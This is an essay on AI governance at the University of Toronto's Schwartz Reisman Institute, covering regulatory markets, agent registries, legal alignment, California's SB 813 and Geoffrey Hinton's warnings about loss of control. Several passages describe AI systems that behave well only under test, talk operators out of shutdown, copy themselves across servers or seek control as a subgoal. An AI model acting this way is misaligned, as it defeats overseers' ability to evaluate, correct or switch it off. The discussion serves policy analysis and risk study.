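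In an invented example, a city admits driverless taxis on condition that they cause at most 2 injury crashes per million kilometres, and it licenses two regulators, Alder and Birch. Alder connects its software to every car, slows a fleet down wherever near misses become frequent, and charges 2 cents per kilometre. Birch makes companies test each software update in simulated traffic and charges 1 cent per kilometre. A company whose taxis cover 50 million kilometres a year would pay Alder $1 million or Birch $500,000, so most companies sign with Birch.

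After a year the city counts the crashes. Taxis under Alder had 80 in 50 million kilometres, or 1.6 per million. Taxis under Birch had 390 in 150 million, or 2.6 per million. The city gives Birch six months to improve or lose its licence. Birch adds simulations of cyclists and heavy rain, which lower its crash rate to 1.9 per million and raise its price to 1.5 cents. It now meets the limit and is still cheaper than Alder, so Alder has to cut its costs.

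The scheme's main attraction is that the city never had to work out how to test a driverless taxi. But Alder gained nothing from its better safety record. A company has little reason to pay for a rate of 1.6 when 1.9 is legal, so the city will get roughly the safety it demands and no more. Clark and Hadfield suggest rewarding regulators that do better, either by publicising their results or by giving them exclusive access to part of the market for a time. The city must also allow for differences between the regulators' customers. If the most reckless taxi companies all chose Birch, its figures would look bad even if its methods were good.

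The market could also cross borders without a treaty. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven firms regulate facial recognition for fairness between demographic groups. Three check the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one has panels of people judge cases as a jury would. Canada licenses all seven firms, Japan rejects the one that uses panels, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the three that check only training data. A company that passes the statistical tests can sell in all three countries, while each country keeps its own idea of fairness.

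### Lenient regulators and powerful customers

The obvious objection is that companies will prefer a regulator that finds nothing wrong. Credit rating agencies show how this can happen. Investors originally paid agencies such as Moody's to judge how likely a borrower was to default. In the 1970s the agencies began to charge the borrowers instead. From 1973 US financial rules relied increasingly on the ratings of a few approved agencies, so a borrower needed a good rating to sell its debt to banks and pension funds. The agencies rated the energy company Enron highly up to its bankruptcy in 2001. In 2008 they suddenly cut whole classes of mortgage securities from the top rating to junk.

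Clark and Hadfield blame this mainly on the lack of oversight. The US Securities and Exchange Commission approved the agencies without supervising them and shielded them from lawsuits over bad ratings. In 2006 Congress gave the commission more powers but forbade it to regulate how the agencies arrived at their ratings. Withdrawing approval was never a credible threat, because so many rules depended on the ratings. Clark and Hadfield therefore insist that a government must check what its regulators achieve and be able to do without any one of them. Rival regulators would help by exposing cheats, and officials would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

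Two agencies dominate the credit ratings market, and Clark and Hadfield would limit market shares to prevent such dominance among private regulators. But they also cite evidence that Standard & Poor's, after errors had damaged its reputation, won back business by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. More competition alone would therefore not have made ratings reliable. Competition lowers the price of regulators' services, but it improves their work only if somebody measures the results.

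Measuring costs money that governments may not spend. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing select and manage the staff who certified its planes. Government investigators reported in 2015 that one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing such work for the agency, had reviewed the work of only nine in a year. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and the other in 2019. An independent regulator would not have answered to Boeing's managers, and fees from companies would cover part of the cost of regulation. But the government would still have to pay for its own experts, and Hadfield and Clark concede that their model cannot fix a lack of political will.

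Large companies could also capture a regulator that depends on their business. Clark and Hadfield would require regulators to be independent of their customers and would make it easy for companies to switch regulators, for example by having the old regulator hand its test results to the new one. They also want regulators to hold licences from several governments, since it is harder to capture five or six governments than one. A scheme for auditing medical devices already works much like this. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the same private audit. The scheme is popular with companies, and the number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, but Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to tell whether it made devices safer.

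Limiting each regulator's market share doesn't stop a single customer from supplying most of a regulator's income. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so each would be such a customer. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market with two or three companies could hardly support competing regulators. A company might also buy its regulator. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models the incentives of regulators and AI companies, raises this possibility but doesn't resolve it.

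England and Wales have come closest to trying the whole design, but for lawyers rather than AI. Since the Legal Services Act of 2007, a government-appointed board has approved and supervised the bodies that regulate lawyers, and lawyers pay those bodies. New kinds of legal business won about a third of the market within three to six years. The regulators changed little, because a solicitor who wanted a different regulator would have had to retrain for another profession. Clark and Hadfield conclude that the right to switch regulators is useless if switching is too difficult.

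### Disasters too rare to count

A city can correct its regulators after counting crashes, but waiting until after an engineered pandemic would be far too late. Suppose a government allows each AI model at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a mass-casualty disaster, but a regulator's methods are so poor that the real chance is 1 in 100. If it oversees ten models for five years, the probability of no disaster is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the regulator would probably have a perfect record despite allowing ten times the permitted risk.

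Hadfield and Clark address this with the example of biological weapons. The government first announces when it will license firms for red-teaming, attacking a model to find what harm it can do, and sets a date by which every developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, must have hired such a firm. A group of experts then judges the firms by the principle that their tests must justify high confidence that skilled attackers could not use the model to make terrorists better at producing biological weapons. The experts decide what counts as high confidence, review the firms often, and replace the principle with more exact requirements as they learn.

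This is a sensible way to regulate something nobody can count, but it gives up much of what made the market attractive. The experts have no results to judge, so they judge methods, which requires the technical skill that governments are supposed to lack. Numerical limits on test results don't remove the difficulty. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires a generative model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse. That may be adequate for offensive remarks, but a model that answered one in twenty requests for help with a pathogen would be extremely dangerous. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would meet the limit and also pass the red team's tests.

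Regulatory markets are therefore better suited to the harms that ethics researchers study than to catastrophic risk. Thousands of employers use hiring software, and it makes enough decisions for an auditor to find a pattern of harm within months. Catastrophic risk comes mostly from a few developers, and there may be no such pattern to find before a disaster. The same legal design can serve both, but regulators could rely on measured outcomes only for the harms that ethics researchers study.

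### Registering models and agents

A government can't check that every developer has hired a regulator unless it knows who the developers are. In a July 2023 article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Hadfield and co-authors called for a national registry of large AI models. Hadfield and Clark cite the registry as one of the further tools governments will need as powerful models spread, including models anybody can download.

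The principle is familiar from company law, where a business must register with the state before it can trade as a company. In China, which already has an AI registry, a 2021 regulation requires providers of recommendation algorithms to disclose their name, the type of algorithm, details of how it works and their own assessment of its safety and security. China later extended the duty to generative AI services that could influence public opinion. With such a registry, officials know whom to question when a model causes problems. Registration does not make the model safer, however, and officials cannot use it to keep track of a downloadable model once thousands of people run altered copies.

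AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as buying goods with little supervision, need registration for a different reason. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that markets depend on people knowing who they are dealing with, and that no identity system exists for agents. Suppose an agent orders 5,000 chairs from a small manufacturer, sends a forged proof of payment and disappears. The manufacturer may have only an email address. If agents had to show a registered identifier, the manufacturer could use it to find a person or company to sue.

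The owner might reply that he had asked for 50 chairs and never imagined a forgery. This is a difficulty because the law seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. One solution is strict liability, under which the owner pays anyway. Another is to make the agent a legal person that can be sued in its own name. Hadfield and Koh note that the agent would then need assets for a court to seize. Otherwise, legal personhood would protect the owner more than the victim. If an agent with $1,000 does $400,000 worth of damage, the victim loses $399,000 and the owner loses nothing. A law on agent personhood would need to require adequate assets or insurance.

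Deployers also need an incentive to register their agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a two-level scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Basic registration gives the agent an identifier. Standard registration also records its purpose, its responsible deployer, the data it can use and how independently it acts, and in return the deployer gets legal protections. People who build agents for fraud would not register them, so the scheme depends on banks and online shops turning unregistered agents away.

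An identifier that helps the police trace a rogue agent could also help a company track everything the agent's owner buys. The registry's designers would have to weigh loss of control over agents against loss of privacy, and they would need help from researchers on both risk and ethics.

### Law as a guide for the machine

Regulatory markets and registries act on the companies and people behind an AI system, while legal alignment aims to make the system itself follow the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) defines the field as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods, and divides it into three lines of research.

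The simplest approach is to have AI systems follow the content of existing law. An AI system that writes advertisements would avoid fraudulent claims just as a human copywriter must, even though fraud law doesn't apply to software. Developers would have to decide which country's law the system follows, which areas of law count, and how reliably it must obey. Some legal concepts are hard to apply to AI, since many crimes depend on intent and it is unclear what a machine's intent would be. In 2025, O'Keefe and colleagues went further and proposed changing the law to place duties directly on AI systems.

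Another line of research borrows the methods judges use when a rule is unclear. Such methods are useful because rules are always incomplete, as Hadfield's work on contracts showed. For example, a developer may tell a model to "uphold fairness" and add a few examples. A judge with an equally vague statute can compare earlier cases, consult the law's purpose and follow established rules for reading ambiguous words. Researchers have begun to apply these rules of interpretation to models' constitutions.

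The last line of work uses legal relationships as a model. The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as employees and brokers. It limits what they may do, sometimes requires them to ask before acting, and sets when they may delegate a task. An AI agent that delegates work to other AI agents raises the same questions, and Kolt had applied agency law to them in 2025.

Kolt and colleagues prefer law to company-written principles mainly because of where it comes from. In a democracy, voters can remove the legislators, courts have to give reasons, and centuries of disputes have tested the rules. A company can rewrite its principles for a model whenever it likes. But relying on law offers no protection where the law itself discriminates, which is also a problem for Hadfield's appeal to courts. Kolt and colleagues limit their case to law made through legitimate processes and call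 it a lower bound that other kinds of alignment must supplement.

That lower bound has a gap when it comes to catastrophic risk. Laws for human beings contain no duty to let oneself be switched off, because nobody may switch a person off. An AI system that broke into another company's computers to copy itself there would be committing a crime by human standards, but one that talked its operators out of shutting it down might break no law. Developers would have to write a rule requiring AI systems to accept shutdown themselves, or persuade a legislature to do it.

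There is little evidence on whether legal alignment works. According to Kolt and colleagues, most existing tests measure how well models perform legal tasks, and few measure whether an agent obeys the law while doing something else. A high score on the bar exam, for example, doesn't show that a model would refrain from writing a fraudulent advertisement.

The survey spans ethics and catastrophic risk, covering biased outputs and leaked personal data as well as bioweapons and models that conceal their misalignment. Little of the credit belongs to the institute, though, because none of the 17 authors lists the institute as an affiliation. Kolt is at the Hebrew University, and Hadfield lists Johns Hopkins and the Vector Institute but remains a faculty affiliate in Toronto. Kolt is linked to the institute through co-authors, having written a 2023 report on how AI disrupts existing regulation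 with Hadfield and Jamie Sandhu, a policy researcher at the institute. Two further articles with Hadfield and others followed in 2024.

### California's SB 813 and the question of adoption

In April 2024 the institute brought together 33 experts to plan how a government might set up a regulatory market. According to the institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, the experts found that governments still needed clear goals and more technical staff, and that the market needed licensing and insurance. They recommended pilot projects.

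California came closest to adopting this approach. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced Senate Bill 813 in February 2025. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored the bill, and Hadfield became a senior adviser to Fathom the same year. The first drafts, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Applicants would have had to explain how they would deal with cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, manipulation, and models that act autonomously or escape. That list comes largely from catastrophic-risk research.

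Certification was voluntary in these drafts, and developers would have sought it for protection in court. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the benefit as civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI. Another draft offered only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman discussed such an opt-in scheme in The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*. The host thought uncertainty about liability would persuade many companies to join.

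The legislature then removed the protection. It also gave the attorney general's role in the bill to a new AI commission, and later to the existing Government Operations Agency instead. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the governor signed it on 9 September. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that McNerney's office and Fathom consider it the first state framework of its kind in the country. The act, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up a system that differs from a regulatory market at almost every step.

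| Regulatory market | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|
| Government sets the results that AI companies must achieve | The agency sets criteria for verifiers and no required results for AI |
| Government licenses private regulators | The agency designates verifiers and writes procedures for suspending them |
| Companies must buy oversight | No company has to hire a verifier |
| Regulators can impose requirements and fines | Verifiers assess risks and have no power to fine |
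| Government audits what regulators achieve | Verifiers report yearly on their methods, funding and conflicts of interest |

The act does contain a good rule against leniency. A verifier may charge the company it assesses, but the payment must not depend on the result. But companies have little reason to pay for an audit, because in a lawsuit over harm from AI, one that follows the agency's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. A company might still want one to reassure customers or insurers. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria, so the scheme has produced no results yet. Hadfield herself would not expect a voluntary market to be enough. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, she and Freedman argue that government can do things private governance cannot.

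Registration has spread further, but not because of the institute's work. China created its algorithm registry two years before Hadfield's article for Carnegie. The European Union requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems, which *Law at the Speed of AI* treats as a first step towards registering agents. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for AI agents in 2026. Standards could make identifiers for agents technically possible, but they don't require anyone to use them.

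The Schwartz Reisman Institute promised in its 2021–24 plan to count adoptions, allowing five to seven years and relying partly on media mentions. It has since pointed to the telecommunications company TELUS, which had the firm Armilla AI test its customer-service chatbot for accuracy, robustness and bias. By the institute's account, TELUS acted independently, and no government had set the outcome or licensed the tester, so this is an ordinary private audit. SB 813 is a stronger candidate, through Hadfield's work with Fathom after she stepped down as the institute's director. It would count as one partial adoption, because it adopts only the licensing step.

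## Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 warnings and the institute's part in them

The institute's 2021 plan did not count extinction or loss of control among the harms of AI. Both became public topics in Toronto in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to warn that AI might take control away from people. He was already on the institute's Advisory Board, which it says he joined while still a vice-president at Google, so his appointment was not a response to the warnings. Most of his talks that year had little to do with the institute, but it helped organise one of them, the lecture of 27 October.

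### From Google to Convocation Hall

Hinton changed his mind about AI while trying to reduce its power use, according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*. By one estimate, ChatGPT used a gigawatt-hour of electricity a day, while a human brain runs on about 12 watts. Hinton tried to build AI that worked more like a brain. It needed less power, but it performed worse and passed on what it had learned much more slowly. He had assumed for nearly 50 years that brains would stay ahead of AI, but he now decided he had been wrong. On 2 May 2023 he announced on the front page of The New York Times that he was leaving Google.

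On 25 May Hinton lectured on the subject in Cambridge. The summary in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), is much the same as the one for his Toronto lecture five months later. The Toronto institute had listed CSER among its peers. On 22 June the University of Toronto released its own interview with him, *The Godfather in Conversation* (2023). In it, he advised young researchers to compare how many people were improving AI with how many were trying to keep it under control, and to ask where they could make the most difference. In its introduction to the interview, the university mentioned the institute once, as one of many initiatives that support responsible AI.

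On 28 June Hinton spoke at Collision, a technology conference that expected nearly 40,000 people. The university was one of the event's partners. In an on-stage interview with Nick Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, Hinton named six risks: bias and discrimination, unemployment, online echo chambers, fake news, "battle robots" and the end of humanity. He complained that 99 very smart people were making AI better for every one working out how to stop it from taking over, according to the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*.

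Radical Ventures, a Toronto investment firm, organised Hinton's conversation with Fei-Fei Li on 4 October to open a course for researchers who want to found AI companies. Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, had built the image database that Hinton's students used in 2012 to demonstrate the power of neural networks. The event's partners included the university, Stanford and the Vector Institute, where Hinton is chief scientific adviser. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li draw thousands to talk about responsible AI* does not list the Schwartz Reisman Institute as a partner.

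Li said she had become anxious around 2018, after Cambridge Analytica obtained the personal data of about 87 million Facebook users. She spoke of "so many catastrophic risks", but her example was privacy. One engineering student in the audience said the event had helped persuade her to take another degree, because privacy and fairness are easier to study at a university.

The institute and the university's computer science department hosted the lecture of 27 October in collaboration with the Vector Institute and the Cosmic Future Initiative, a programme of the arts and science faculty. Hinton filled the 1,730-seat Convocation Hall. Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist and an associate director of the institute, ran the question session, and the institute later put the recording online, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton*. The institute did not commission a new argument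 from Hinton, who used the same title and abstract at MIT in November for Hinton (2023), *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, and the same title in Oxford the following February, according to the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024). The Toronto event added an audience of scholars and nearly an hour for their questions.

### Why digital intelligence might win

Hinton's abstract in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Visionary Thinkers* begins by comparing two ways of computing. A digital computer uses a lot of energy and needs precisely made parts, but any other computer of the same kind can run exactly the same program. Hinton calls the program immortal in the sense that it survives on other machines if one breaks. A brain uses little energy because it exploits the quirks of its own cells, but its knowledge is useless in any other brain and is lost when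 its owner dies. People can pass on some of it by teaching, which Hinton describes as getting the learner to imitate the teacher's outputs, but this is slow.

Digital copies of a neural network can directly share what they learn. The network stores its knowledge in weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its artificial neurons affect each other. Suppose two copies both have a certain weight at 0.500. One is trained on medical papers, which it would predict better if the weight were 0.040 higher. The other is trained on court judgments, which it would predict better if the weight were 0.010 lower. Both copies add the average of the two changes, 0.015, which brings the weight to 0.515. After doing this for every weight, each copy has learned something from texts that only the other was trained on. A medical student and a law student can't share knowledge this way, because their brains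 are wired differently.

Hinton believes this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He also says that backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to change each weight, scales better than any learning method yet found for brain-like hardware. He has since said that future systems will be billions of times better than people at sharing information. This figure is plausible if information is measured in bits. If a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits and a model has a trillion weights, sharing even one bit per weight transfers ten billion times as much as the sentence. But many of those bits are redundant, and one good sentence can save somebody months of work. The argument is convincing about how much experience digital systems can pool, but less precise about how much more intelligent that makes them.

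### Understanding and control

Hinton spoke for about 56 minutes, according to the outline in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?* He spent more than half of that time on whether language models understand what they say, and less than eight minutes on whether people could control a superintelligence.

His case for understanding rests on a tiny language model he built in 1985. It unified two apparently different theories of meaning, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, which describes a later version of the talk. In one theory, a word's meaning is a set of features, such as "female" and "older generation" for "aunt". In the other, it is the word's relations to other words. Hinton's network learned facts about two family trees and had to predict missing names in statements about how people were related.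 Without being given any features, it developed ones such as a person's generation and branch of the family, because these helped it predict the names. It therefore learned features from the relations between words, and used those features to complete statements it had not seen.

Hinton thinks that large models do the same on a vast scale, and that people do too. When critics object that models are different from people, he asks them how people work. At a Vector Institute event in early 2024, he said that only Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of neural networks, had an answer, which is that people manipulate symbols by rules. Hinton also teased Marcus for believing that models understand nothing yet are extremely dangerous, according to IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*. The teasing was unfair, since a computer worm understands nothing and can do enormous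 damage. Similarly, Hinton could be wrong about understanding and still be right that people could lose control of AI systems, if the systems plan and persuade well enough.

The argument about control begins with the goals people give machines. A useful AI system will have to choose its own intermediate steps, or subgoals, just as soldiers ordered to defeat the enemy decide where to point each gun. One subgoal that helps with almost everything is to "get more control", as Hinton put it in Rothman (2023), *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*. Hinton doesn't expect an off switch to help, because a system much cleverer than its operators could talk them out of using it. He compares people in that position to two-year-olds in charge of an adult, who would only have to promise them free candy.

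Hinton says digital minds might be less prone to religion and war than people, because they did not evolve. But he thinks people probably couldn't stop one that wanted control. He therefore considers how to ensure that none ever wants it the most urgent research question. In Convocation Hall, he guessed that AI would take over and that humanity was "just a passing stage" in the evolution of intelligence, but said he hoped he was wrong.

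The weakest step in the argument is from saying that a subgoal would be useful to saying that a system will pursue it. A system told to book a flight would gain little from taking over the airline, but one told to maximise a company's profits for ten years could gain a great deal from controlling competitors, regulators and its own off switch. The danger therefore depends on how open-ended the goals are, and on whether the system treats people's objections as a reason not to act. Hadfield's proposed loss for acts that the community would call wrongful is meant to ensure that it does. But nobody has shown that this would work in a system much cleverer than the people who trained it, so the proposal does not yet answer Hinton's warning.

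Hinton declined to sign the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month halt. He explained at the Vector event that there was too much money in going fast for anyone to slow AI down. He wanted a huge research effort to make AI benevolent instead. He thought the most important regulation would stop companies from releasing large models for anyone to download and alter. He compared such releases to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack.

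### Questions from the audience

The question session lasted about 52 minutes. People asked whether knowing more about a model's inner workings would help control it, and whether AI could have come up with the law of gravity. Shalev Lifshitz, an undergraduate in McIlraith's research group, pressed Hinton on whether tools like ChatGPT truly understand what they are doing, and Hinton said they do. Lifshitz remained undecided and thought the answer depended on the definition of understanding, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*.

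Jennifer Nagel, a philosopher at the university's Mississauga campus, was more hopeful. She said she didn't have to be cleverer than Hinton to interest him, as long as she knew something he didn't or saw a problem in a new way. She suggested that the best AI systems might find people interesting for the same reason and take their side. The institute's account doesn't include Hinton's reply, but he had already answered a similar suggestion from Elon Musk, who thought machines would keep people around out of curiosity. Hinton told Toronto Life that this was "a pretty thin thread for existence to hang on". Nagel's version is somewhat stronger because it gives machines a reason to value people's independence as well as their survival, though it would still leave the decision with the machines.

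Hinton advised students to work on AI safety. He named three researchers who already did: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and former Toronto student, and Hinton's Toronto colleagues Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, who both received chairs at the institute the following year.

None of the questions in the institute's account concerned discrimination, privacy or working conditions. Two days earlier, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who studies fairness and criticises exaggerated claims about AI, spoke at the institute's weekly seminar. He and Hinton would have had much to disagree about, but the institute hosted them at separate events rather than in a joint discussion.

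### Objections in Toronto

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Toronto AI company Cohere, published his objection on the day Hinton spoke with Li, writing that stoking existential fear of AI had "served as a distraction", as CP24's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says the world is heeding warnings* reports. To address what he considered the most likely and immediate threats, he proposed three priorities instead: protecting sensitive data, reducing bias and misinformation, and knowing when people should supervise AI.

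Gomez had a commercial interest in the question, since Cohere sells language models to customers who worry about their data. But his list is close to what many ethics researchers would have written, and Hinton's own list included bias and fake news. He and Hinton differed more about which dangers to fear than about whether people should stay in charge. Gomez's third priority also matters for loss of control, because the decision about when a person must approve a machine's action is the same whether the machine might be unfair or might be escaping supervision.

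The day before Hinton's Collision talk, the journal Nature published an editorial that, by his summary, accused those who warned of extinction of drawing attention away from actual risks. Hinton replied that the danger was real and not just science fiction. This didn't answer the complaint about attention, since a real danger can still get more attention than it deserves.

At Collision, Hinton also played down bias, calling it "relatively easy to fix compared to all the other things", according to Hemmadi (2023), *Existential risk of AI is ‘not just science fiction’*. He said engineers can analyse and correct a system trained on skewed data, and that they need only make it significantly less biased than what it replaces.

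This is a sensible aim, but it isn't always clear when a system has met it. Suppose a bank's staff wrongly reject 20 per cent of creditworthy minority applicants and 10 per cent of other creditworthy applicants. New software reduces these rates to 12 per cent and 6 per cent. The software looks fairer because the gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 6, but minority applicants are still twice as likely to be wrongly rejected. Engineers can easily measure both figures, but much of the work in AI ethics begins with deciding which one matters and what the bank owes the people it rejects.

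The critics in these reports are executives, AI researchers and the editors of Nature. None of the reports quotes a reply from an ethics scholar at the University of Toronto. Such criticism reached the university two years later, at the conference *Who's Afraid of AI?*, where Hinton and Li were the main speakers. The institute co-presented the conference, according to its *Geoffrey Hinton awarded Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering*. In Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton*, one of the panellists objected that people at the event had accepted on Hinton's word that superintelligence was coming.

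### The paper in Science

Three days before the Convocation Hall lecture, Hinton and 23 other experts released a paper on the dangers of advanced AI and what to do about them (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). Science published the final version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024, by then with 25 authors. Three of them list the institute as an affiliation: Hadfield, its director when the paper first came out; McIlraith; and Tegan Maharaj, a machine-learning researcher. Hinton lists the university and the Vector Institute. The acknowledgements do not credit the Schwartz Reisman Institute with funding or organising the work, so its members seem to have joined as individuals.

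Bengio and colleagues describe two ways people could lose control of AI. In one, developers accidentally train a system to pursue the wrong goals because the reward fails to capture what they intended, a problem for which the paper cites Hadfield's work on incomplete contracts. Such a system might win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across servers to avoid interference. In the other, which doesn't require anyone to plot, companies, governments and armies hand over decisions to AI because those that still pay people to check the machines fall behind. Duvenaud gave Toronto Life a similar account in 2023, in which people "gradually get squeezed out" of the positions that matter.

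In a paragraph on social harms near the beginning, Bengio and colleagues warn that AI could increase injustice, weaken social stability and make surveillance pervasive. Later they write that attending to present and future harms is "not a question of either/or", because the two often have similar mechanisms and solutions. Their support for this claim is thin. They cite a magazine article that one of them co-wrote and a policy statement from the Center for AI Safety, which works mainly on catastrophic risk.

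The proposals also lean towards catastrophic risk. Bengio and colleagues ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They set out nine areas of research. One concerns reducing bias and accounting for the values of the many populations that AI affects, while the other eight mostly concern deceptive or unpredictable systems, dangerous abilities and defences against misuse. They want governments to register frontier systems, protect whistleblowers and give outside auditors full access. Developers would have to show that their plans keep the risk acceptable, and governments would be ready to license or halt exceptionally capable systems. Bengio and colleagues cite Hadfield and Clark's work on regulatory markets and a brief by the AI Now Institute for the principle that regulation should match the size of the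 risk.

They also want to spare small, predictable models from undue bureaucracy. That is reasonable if the worry is a machine that escapes control, but a small, predictable program that sorts job applicants can still consistently reject the wrong people. Regulators who went mainly by a model's size would miss many of the systems that ethics researchers study.

The paper comes closer to joint scholarship than anything else Hinton did that year, because it covers both subjects and has three authors from an institute that hosts both. It falls short mainly because most of its authors are machine-learning researchers and none is best known for work on discrimination or labour. Maharaj perhaps comes closest to connecting the two fields. She co-wrote *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which presented the dangers of more independent AI systems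 to ethics researchers at the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

### The board seat and later statements

Hinton is one of eight members of the Schwartz Reisman Institute's Advisory Board for 2024–26, which advises on strategy. Yoshua Bengio and Jack Clark sat on the first board but are not on this one. Heather Reisman, one of the institute's donors, is on the current board, so she now has a formal advisory role.

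The Hinton Lectures began in Toronto in 2024. The AI Safety Foundation, a Canadian charity, helped to create them, and the Global Risk Institute, which specialises in risk management for financial firms, presented the first event. The speaker, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, put the chance that AI will lead to human extinction at 10 per cent and the chance of immense economic benefit at 50 per cent. The Schwartz Reisman Institute does not run the lectures, but it is connected to them through Duvenaud and Grosse. Both sit with Hinton on the foundation's board and on the committee that nominates speakers, according to Rickwood (2024), *AI Risks and Rewards in the Hinton Lecture Spotlight*.

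Hinton returned to Convocation Hall in 2025 for a Toronto Tech Week event that the university hosted and the financial group Desjardins presented. This time he shared the stage with Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. Frosst could respond to Hinton in person, whereas Gomez, also of Cohere, had published his objection as a blog post.

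In January 2026 the university announced a gift of US$700,000 from the Good Ventures foundation for Hinton's work on AI safety, which he would do through the institute. According to Goldberg (2026), the money lets him choose the events and conversations where he can do the most for AI safety. Goldberg calls the institute the university's "homebase" for this work. The gift pays for advocacy, not research, but it gives the institute a much larger part in Hinton's warnings than it had in 2023.

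Some of Hinton's views have changed. At Collision he was not convinced that a good AI could stop a bad one from taking control. In 2026 he said that only another superintelligence could deal with a rogue one. He now divides the harms of AI into three kinds: misuse by bad actors, massive job losses, and AI taking over. These do not include bias, which came first on his list in 2023.

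## The 2024 change of leadership and the work of the new chairs

Hadfield stepped down as the institute's director in December 2023. Kelly Lyons, a professor in the university's Faculty of Information, ran the institute for the next six months. On 1 July 2024 David Lie began a four-year term as director, and David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse began five-year terms as chairs, according to the institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024). Hadfield had held the only chair until that June, and the university replaced it with two. The institute's *Our Community* page now lists her at the School of Government and Policy at Johns Hopkins.

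Hadfield's work combined law and alignment, while both new chairs are computer scientists who specialise in AI safety. Lie's field is computer security, though he has a cross-appointment in law and has long collaborated with the legal scholar Lisa Austin, who returned as an associate director in 2024. Of the six people the institute now lists as its leadership, five are computer scientists or engineers and the sixth is its executive director, Monique Crichlow. The turn towards safety began before Lie took over, since the institute credits Sheila McIlraith with a leading part in it.

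Lie wanted the institute and the university to become "the primary places in Canada – and perhaps in the world" for AI safety, according to the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*. He argued that security researchers could help because AI systems do things nobody anticipated. Security researchers routinely assume that somebody is looking for the one case the designers overlooked, and this habit is useful if the AI system itself might be searching for that case.

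Grosse said he was excited to work on catastrophic risks. Duvenaud hoped the institute would become a "centre of gravity" that hosts visitors from law, economics and other fields, so that its members would be credible advisers when governments had to make decisions. Lie uses "AI safety" more broadly than either of them, and his research covers fairness and privacy as well as security. An institute could therefore pursue AI safety in his sense without doing much about extinction.

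Duvenaud has since finished an extended sabbatical on the alignment science team at Anthropic, and The Logic reports that his Canada CIFAR AI chair, a separate national research post, was among those renewed in 2026. Grosse is still both a professor in Toronto and a member of the technical staff on Anthropic's alignment team. He works on training data attribution, which means estimating which of a model's training documents led it to behave in a certain way. Few of the institute's technical projects are so clearly useful for both alignment and ethics. The method might trace a model's plea not to be switched off to science fiction about frightened computers, or a sexist answer about nurses to the web pages behind it.

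### The 2025–28 plan and the boards

The new strategic plan aims to steer advanced AI "toward safety, ethics, and the public good", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Happening*. It focuses on safe AI systems, data integrity and technology's social effects. The institute also wants to advance interdisciplinary research, turn its findings into policy and strengthen its leadership in AI governance.

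The institute's 2021 plan started from the failure of law to keep up with AI, and regulatory innovation was one of its four objectives. That focus reflected Hadfield's interests as clearly as "safe AI systems" in the newer plan reflects Lie's. Both plans include interdisciplinary work. The newer one makes risk research and ethics research each more visible, but it puts safe systems and social impacts under separate headings, so the institute could succeed at both without the two groups reading each other's papers.

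The division of posts makes this more likely. Both chairs work on catastrophic risk, while most of the eight research leads work on subjects such as trust, human rights, fairness in group decisions, creativity and people's relationships with machines. McIlraith and Karina Vold are the main exceptions.

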